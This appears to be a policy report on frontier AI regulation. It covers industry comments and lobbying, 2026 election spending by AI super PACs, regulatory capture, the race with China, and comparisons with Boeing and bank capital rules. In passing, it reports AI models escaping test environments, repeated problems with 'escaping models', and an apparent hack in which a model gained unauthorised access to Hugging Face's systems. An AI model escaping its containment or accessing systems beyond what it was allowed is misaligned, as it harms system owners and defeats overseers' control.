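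A business comment of typical length had only about four citations, mostly to websites. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

About half of the comments from businesses cited something the business itself had produced, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters, or 5% of the total, made 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of those commenters were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

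This is evidence against the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. If companies were overwhelming agencies with evidence, their comments should contain more of it. The result is also slightly embarrassing for the industry, which often calls for "evidence-based" policy.

However, it doesn't rule out other versions of the theory. Wagner was worried about volume, which a comparison at equal length doesn't measure. A company that sends 60 pages where a charity sends six gives the agency's staff far more to read, even if it cites fewer sources per page. A citation count also misses information that only a company has. A lab might persuade an agency that a test is impossible by describing its own systems, without citing anybody. And trade associations often speak for the same companies, so some of industry's evidence may be submitted under their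 names.

It is also unclear what effect these comments had, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. The research on other subjects that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some of it finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But one study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned a comment from a well-resourced group only to reject it, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

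### Safety as an argument against oversight

A company may gain more by changing the kind of rule a government considers than by arguing over its details. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use safety to do this. Tran and colleagues summarise its argument as follows: technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

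Suppose a legislature is considering compulsory audits, and a lab replies that it has a new technique for blocking dangerous requests and will help write an industry standard for it. The technique may work very well, but the legislators are now discussing how good it is instead of who should check the lab.

The White House accord fits this pattern fairly well, since it set voluntary controls in response to reports of models escaping their test environments. But concern about safety also produced SB 53, which is binding, and Anthropic's chief executive uses warnings about loss of control to argue for an agency that could block a training run. Since claims about safety can lead to either voluntary standards or strict laws, their presence in a debate is not evidence of capture. A better test is whether a lab offers a safety measure in addition to outside oversight or in place of it.

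### Lobbying

Lobbying spending has risen quickly at the newer labs. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no, a Norwegian technology site), citing the *Financial Times*, gives figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in previous years. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

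Lobbying spending kept rising into the autumn. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's spike to criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The wider technology industry spends much more. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations.

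OpenAI and Anthropic's own spending on lobbying is modest by Washington standards. Organisations reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. At their rate in the first half of 2026, the two companies would together spend about $11.5 million in a year, or 0.2% of that total. The $11.5 million would still exceed CAISI's whole annual budget.

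Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. In Washington that year, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI. The European figure predates the final AI Act, but both figures are strong evidence of unequal access.

Lobbying spending and meetings don't show what the companies got. A company may increase its spending because it is winning and wants more, or because it is frightened. The larger companies' totals also include lobbying on tax, competition law and other issues.

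### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a record $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describe where much of the money came from and where it went.

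| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit but barred it from using the money on elections |
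| New York's 12th District (Democratic primary) | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Florida's 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, who won | About $860,000 for Scott Singer, who lost |
| Nebraska's Senate seat | No reported spending in these accounts | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, who won |

The New York primary in June was the most expensive contest. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what the industry's opponents of regulation gained from the $8.1 million they spent.

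After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount, $4.8 million, came from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres, and went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points.

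White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together. The side these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto groups supplied about two-thirds of the money, so the result is better evidence about crypto's influence than about AI's.

Win rates can also overstate a group's influence on elections. The largest crypto network boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of these were safe seats, and that the network won only ten of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such spending does not change who sits in Congress, but it can buy access, because members who were going to win anyway still know who paid for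 the advertisements.

Industry spending may also work by scaring legislators. One who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to write a bill like his, and that decision would not show up in any election result. The threat is probably less frightening since November. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

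The side that wanted light regulation may not have spent the most. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million in late October, less than half of the $79 million total. Trackers classify groups differently, so the gap is uncertain, but Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, also describes fast growth in spending on the safety side.

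*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main goal of the networks backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI figures, though not of Public First, was to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws the month before Leading the Future launched, and Congress has not overridden those laws since. If industry money had captured Congress, overriding them is the first thing Congress would have done.

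### Labs against labs

Much of this money came from people in the same industry with opposing aims. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president gave to opposing networks. Leading the Future and Public First backed different candidates in Florida.

These disputes make some kinds of capture harder. Stigler's theory works best when every firm in an industry gains from the same rule. If three of six firms gain and the others lose, their spending against each other will partly cancel out. Disagreement also helps officials who lack technical knowledge. If OpenAI tells a senator that a test is impossible, the senator can ask Anthropic, which has similar expertise and a reason to point out mistakes.

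But labs that argue with each other over policy are not representing the public. Where they agree, there may be no well-funded opponent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, all want labs to keep writing their own safety frameworks, at least at first. And a dispute between two labs about tests for biological weapons does not help represent people rejected for jobs by biased software.

One lab could also get the rules it wants despite opposition from the others. If Congress adopted rules that suited only Anthropic, whether they were good would not depend on Anthropic's support or OpenAI's opposition. Public disagreement may also exaggerate the labs' real differences. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

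### From access to capture

Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. The surveys, counts and spending totals can't meet that test, because none of them follows a particular rule from one draft to the next. Individual episodes come closer:

| Episode | Evidence of influence | What is missing for a finding of capture |
|---|---|---|
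| Cuts to SB 53, 2025 | Strong: legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns | Agreement that the provisions they cut were worth their cost |
| Discrimination in the EU code, 2024–25 | Suggestive: the change followed private meetings | Proof that companies, and not the legal argument, persuaded the chairs |
| White House accord, 2026 | Very strong: Zuckerberg wrote the first draft | Evidence that the government would otherwise have done more |
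| Federal override of state laws, 2025–26 | Weak so far: industry's supporters have not got it through Congress | The outcome itself |

SB 53 is the best candidate for a case of industry capture. The legislature's own analysis links the cuts to industry's objections, which is unusually direct evidence that the objections caused them. The experts' report that preceded the law also provides a model of the public interest against which to judge it.

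Even so, it is hard to show that the cuts did harm. The compulsory audits that legislators removed would not have started until 2030, so removing them made no difference to the Hugging Face hack in 2026, which OpenAI did not have to report. The narrower definition of a reportable incident may have mattered more. Someone could also defend the higher revenue threshold as a way to spare smaller developers. If this was capture, it was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since Californians are probably still better off with the law than without it.

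The accord is the clearest example of the difference between influence and capture. Companies drafted the text themselves, which is as much influence as they could ask for. But the administration already preferred working with companies to regulating them, and the accord may have moved policy slightly toward more oversight than was likely without it. Earlier lobbying may explain this preference, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

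The evidence does not establish that industry has captured frontier AI policy. The companies have much better access than anyone else and have changed the text of important rules, but they have also lost some of the fights they cared about most. The narrower claim that industry opponents weakened SB 53 in ways that left the public worse off is plausible, and better records of who asked for which cut could confirm it.

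This verdict covers how rules are written much better than how they are enforced. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said little about enforcement, probably because in early 2024 there was almost nothing to enforce. Enforcement of the new AI laws has still barely begun. If regulators go easy on the labs by not opening investigations, that will be harder to detect than a clause deleted from a draft rule.

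## Does competition with China leave time for careful drafting?

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that the United States cannot afford them because China would overtake it. Companies that would have to follow the rules have an obvious reason to appeal to the national interest in this way, but the argument could still be right. It has three premises:

1. The American lead over China is small.
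2. Losing the lead would harm security.
3. Safety rules cost time.

If all three are true, it seems the rules should be light or written by whoever can write them fastest.

Mark Zuckerberg made a bold version of this argument in August 2026 when he wrote, according to Axios, that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could "add significant risk to American leadership". He treats a month's delay as a serious matter, though he doesn't go as far as saying it would lose the United States its lead.

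### How large is the lead?

Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier range from six weeks to nine months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched a Claude model from February at hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

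Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used two indexes to estimate how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced on 16 July, trails the US frontier. It was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. A preliminary estimate on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each test is, put it about 5.3 months behind. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, also found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

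In CAISI's results, how GLM-5.2 compared with leading American models depended heavily on the test. On one set of school mathematics problems it scored 98.6%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. PortBench is unpublished, so developers can't easily train a model for it. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, but when the best models score close to 100% on many tests, a small difference in scores can represent several months of progress.

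These estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A rule-maker would rather know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, though this is less certain because it is a forecast. None of the comparisons include American labs' stronger unreleased models, so the real lead is probably larger.

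The lead may also be growing. Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for developers to train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly for this reason. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

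Chinese developers may find ways around these limits. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

A reasonable estimate of the lead over China is four to nine months, and a one-month delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same delay would use up two-thirds of the lead, so the strength of Zuckerberg's warning depends heavily on which index is right.

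### Does the lead make anyone safer?

Amodei has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country needs factories, energy, engineers and allies to turn a slightly better model into military power. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, Bauschard sees no good reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

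The value of a short lead is clearest in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards. If defenders can use a stronger model some months before attackers have an equivalent, they can find and fix many flaws first.

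A lead over China gives time to prepare defences, but this helps only if somebody uses the time that way. A lab can also lose its lead suddenly if someone steals its model weights. The EU's requirement that developers protect the riskiest models from theft therefore helps to preserve a lead, whatever its drawbacks, and people worried about China have a reason to want at least some safety rules to be strict.

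### Drafting time and waiting time

The third premise combines the time it takes to write a rule with the time it may take to comply with it. Only compliance can slow a lab down. While the EU's independent chairs spent nine months on the code of practice, developers kept training and releasing models. Taking another three months to improve the text would not have set any American lab back in its competition with China.

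Slow drafting carries a different risk, because dangerous models may appear before the rule is finished. That risk would be the same if China had no AI industry. So although competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that make labs wait, it is a poor reason to rush the drafting.

How much a waiting period shortens a lab's lead depends on what the lab can do in the meantime. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead of Chinese labs, and a new law requires a one-month review before each release. Because the American labs can keep building the next model during the review, each release comes out only a month late, and the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there.

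Now suppose a different law adds two months to the development of each new generation of models, which would otherwise take six months. After three generations, American labs have lost six months. If Chinese labs keep up their old pace, the American lead is down to one month. (These figures are invented.) A limit on how soon a lab can use one model to build the next, like the one Amodei wants, could slow development in this way, but a review before release would not.

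A review before release may set labs back even less than the example suggests, because labs use their models internally first. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A review that covered only releases would not have stopped them from using it for research, but would have delayed revenue and the model's benefits to customers.

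Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Meta held back Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security. Zuckerberg cites this as proof that labs will slow down without being told to. If Meta could delay one of its own products for several months, a month's delay is unlikely to be ruinous in itself. But he can fairly reply that a company chooses which product to delay, while what he calls a "rigid process and review timeline" (quoted by TechCentral.ie) could also hold up harmless models.

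There are few good public figures on the cost of complying with frontier AI rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and American companies have kept releasing leading models quickly. By scaling01's dates, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out between 7 April and 9 July, an average of 31 days apart. This pace makes it hard to argue that disclosure rules have taken away much of the United States' lead. It doesn't show that strict rules would slow developers only a little, since SB 53 mainly requires documents and doesn't make anyone wait to release a model.

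### China's own rules

China had binding national rules for chatbots by August 2023, though people who cite the race with China often assume that its labs face none. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of its Interim Measures for generative AI that April and took public comments for a month. It issued the final text in July with six other government bodies.

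In China, a company that offers the public a service that can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this works much like a licence to launch. No American law requires anything similar.

Officials write the rules, but companies and academics advise them, and that advice can change the text. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large model could honestly do. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

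A national standards committee, TC260, writes much of the technical detail, with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei taking part. Under requirements it published in 2024, a developer must ask its model at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Much as in Europe's system for high-risk AI, officials set the goal and a committee that includes companies writes the test.

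However, China's rules focus on what a model says to the public, including whether it contradicts the Communist Party's official values. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including the internal models that worry many American researchers. Chinese officials and experts have discussed loss of control in a national AI safety framework, but the framework is voluntary.

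CAISI's tests suggest that this leaves a lot uncovered. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. American labs that have to prevent this kind of help do carry a burden that their Chinese rivals mostly don't.

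Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American labs while facing an official check before launch, which is some evidence that a country can require review without losing the race. The same check might slow an American lab more, because it is easier to follow a leader than to lead, and distillation probably helped the Chinese developers.

### How long the main rules took

The table shows how long the main rules took from start to adoption. For China, the time runs from the published draft, because officials don't say when they began writing.

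| Rule | Who drafted it | From start to adoption | Time taken | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Zuckerberg, with advice from Huang and officials | State dinner to signing, September 2026 | About a week | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Government agencies | Published draft, April 2023, to final text, July 2023 | 3 months | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Opening meeting, September 2024, to final text, July 2025 | Just over 9 months | No, but following it shows compliance with a binding law |
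| SB 53 | Legislators, drawing on an expert report | Veto of the earlier bill, September 2024, to signature, September 2025 | 12 months | Yes |
| European standards for high-risk AI | A committee with many company employees | Request in May 2023; none approved by February 2026 | At least 33 months | No, but following them shows compliance with a binding law |

In spring 2026, a leading American model came out about once a month. At that pace, the number of months in the table is roughly the number of such models that would come out before a rule was ready. Only the accord kept up with the releases, and it contains no test or threshold that a new model could make obsolete.

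The accord's speed doesn't show that companies are the fastest drafters, because company employees also made up a large part of the European standards committee, which was the slowest of the five. The experts who wrote the EU code had a comparably technical job, though fewer documents to write, and finished in less than a third of the committee's time.

Whether a rule is binding seems to matter more. Nobody had to fight over the accord's wording, because a company that disliked a sentence could still sign the accord and interpret that sentence loosely. A company that expects to be fined under a rule has reason to argue about every word.

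But binding rules can be quick. China's took three months, and in June 2026 a single order from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users. Voluntary rules can also be slow. President Trump ordered a voluntary review process for advanced models that same month, and his administration missed its own 1 August deadline for the details, as Nukta reports.

How quickly a text is drafted probably depends more on how many people can block it than on who writes it or its legal force. Zuckerberg needed a handful of signatures, while the European committee needed consensus among its members and votes from national bodies. The Commerce Department needed nobody's agreement, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes its stated reason as "undefined national security concerns." Five rules are too few to prove this, but if it's right, a government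 can speed up drafting by letting one small group, not necessarily the labs, decide after hearing everyone, as the EU did with its code.

SB 53 also took less time than the table suggests. Once the expert report was finished, less than three months passed between the bill gaining its main provisions and the governor signing it. The legislature could move quickly because the careful part of the work was already done.

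### Acting before the rule is finished

A legislature can pass a short interim rule with an expiry date while experts work on a better one. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, California could have passed a one-page rule requiring labs, for the next 18 months, to report any case in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems. If the rule was badly worded, the damage would end when it expired.

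If the interim rule lapses on its expiry date, companies have the same incentive to delay its replacement as they had with the EU's standards for high-risk systems. If it stays in force until the regulator adopts a permanent rule, and is stricter than the permanent rule is likely to be, a company that dislikes it has a reason to help finish the permanent one.

Temporary rules can also become permanent through neglect. China's Interim Measures are temporary in name but have no expiry date. Restrictions on regulators can have expiry dates too. The proposed federal override of state AI laws would last three years, after which Congress would have to decide whether it had worked.

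Another way to save time is to keep the goal in the law and put technical details in an annex that a regulator can change. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission alter the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object and can extend that by three more. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53.

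A regulator could also use this power to loosen the rules, and fewer people watch an agency's technical amendments than a vote in a legislature. Lobbyists would shift their efforts to the agency. The EU's period for objections is a sensible compromise, although if an update takes six months, half a dozen new models may be released before it applies.

### Slowing the labs instead

If rules can't keep up with AI, governments could slow AI down. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on safety work. The idea made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He does not want to stop altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wants to slow progress, but not halt it.

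The race argument is most serious when applied to a real slowdown, because labs would have to wait. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American labs slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

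If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs' progress from distillation would slow too, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. Chinese labs would then catch up more slowly than a simple count of months suggests. Tilmanr and Schaeffer focus particularly on distillation because they think it may have a large influence and is relatively fixable. The delay of Z.ai's flagship model provides some support for this, although one anonymous source said stronger safeguards were only part of the reason.

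Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from domestic work and how much from theft and distillation. If most of it is domestic, a two-year slowdown by American labs alone would use up even a nine-month lead. A slowdown of a few months, combined with better protection against theft and distillation, might reduce the American lead very little.

### A deal with China

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to fall behind. Anthropic has suggested what Pielemeier and colleagues describe as a "SALT-like" treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear missile launchers in 1972. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite.

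Verification would be much harder for AI. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training a stronger model. Inspectors inside could learn more, but each government would have to let its main rival examine its most valuable technology. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult and wants coordination only "to the extent this is possible".

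China would also need a reason to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Restricting chips is an obvious way to carry out that threat. But Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, agreeing to slow down would not improve its access to chips.

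The United States and China have little trust to build on. The CFR article relays a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the company's proposal is about safety. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a hoax", but later that month the White House took steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would not limit either country's models, but if the two governments warned each other about escaped agents, they might learn enough to negotiate a stronger agreement.

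### Paris and the United Nations

Countries and companies have reached broader agreements faster by committing to less. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

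The alerts could be useful soon, since labs keep running into similar problems with escaping models. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call therefore gives an American lab no assurance that its Chinese rivals will be careful too.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the UN includes both China and the United States.

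A year is very little time to negotiate such an agreement. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years, though they involved only two countries and weapons that could be counted. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. A deadline can still help, as it did when several companies published their safety frameworks just before the Paris summit in 2025. But each company only had to publish its own document, while Guterres needs rival governments to accept a shared one and let outsiders check whether they follow it.

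## What happened when other industries helped to write their own safety rules?

Rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to know how well they will work in the long run. Other industries have shared the work of regulation with governments for decades, long enough to judge the results from crashes, loan defaults and pollution records. The table covers five of these industries.

| Industry | Who wrote the rules? | Who checked compliance? | Who could punish? |
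|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The regulator | The regulator, and company employees acting for it | The regulator |
| Banking | Regulators wrote the formula, and large banks built the models that fed it | Banks, with supervisors approving each model | Supervisors |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | The trade association | Each company, until outside certification began in 2005 | The association could expel members |
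| Nuclear power | An industry institute, alongside the regulator's own rules | The institute and the regulator | The regulator |
| Securities | An industry-funded body, with the regulator's approval | The same body, under the regulator's supervision | Both |

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturers pay these employees' salaries.

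Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

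*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what the authorised employees knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 an authorised employee agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 another raised concerns about the faults that later contributed to both crashes, but only inside Boeing.

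That year Boeing surveyed its authorised employees. Of those who replied, 39% had felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture" at the FAA, and found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's request. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they had about 600,000 pages of records, including internal messages, which investigators of AI policy mostly lack.

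The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, was more restrained in February 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough.

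So the process failed even though people followed it. Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the simulator result. The government's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures protects passengers only if someone correctly identifies which failures would be catastrophic. For MCAS, that judgment depended on how fast pilots would react, and Boeing had evidence that they might be too slow. A strict public limit on AI risk could fail in the same way if labs supplied the assumptions used to apply it.

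It is harder to say whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had done all the checking itself. Its offices communicated badly with each other, and it approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The watchdog also notes that the FAA had historically kept an excellent safety record, and the agency had delegated work to manufacturers for much of that time. Delegation kept important warnings from the regulator in this case, but that doesn't prove delegation always makes flying more dangerous.

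Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a 2022 policy that requires companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and allows the employees to speak to FAA officials at any time.

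The FAA also tested whether it could again trust Boeing to issue the final certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 planes. It had taken over that task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and gave the whole task back to Boeing in July 2026.

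This is a sensible way to check a company's checkers, and government testers could do something similar with a lab's evaluations. But Boeing knew which weeks it would issue the certificates itself, and the certificates concern whether the factory built each plane properly, whereas MCAS was a design fault. The review of the latest version of the plane, the MAX-7, took almost a decade, and the FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

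### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Basel I, the first international agreement on capital, required as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. This encouraged banks to lend to risky companies, which paid more interest.

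Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. The case for this was much like the case for letting labs write AI rules, since banks know their borrowers better than any official does. Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years.

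*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether the banks' estimates were honest, using the German central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved their models, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old.

Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks in the same year, and each bank uses its own model to estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default next year. Bank A's loan is already under the new system, so a low estimate reduces the capital the bank needs. Bank B's loan is still waiting for approval under that system, so its estimate does not affect how much capital it needs. If Bank A's incentive to estimate low made no difference, the two banks' estimates should match on average.

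For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements. This reduced the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%, so a loan that should have needed €1 million of capital needed only €825,000 to €875,000.

The totals point the same way:

| | Loans where the estimate affected capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
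| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. That figure may overstate the bias, because the period included a recession that even a model built in good faith could have failed to predict. The comparison between two banks avoids this problem, since both were judging the same firm in the same economy.

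The banks seem to have known which loans were riskier, because they charged higher interest on them. Their estimates were furthest below the actual default rates where they had most to gain, such as on loans to low-risk firms, where a small cut in the estimate greatly reduces the capital a bank must hold. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same firm.

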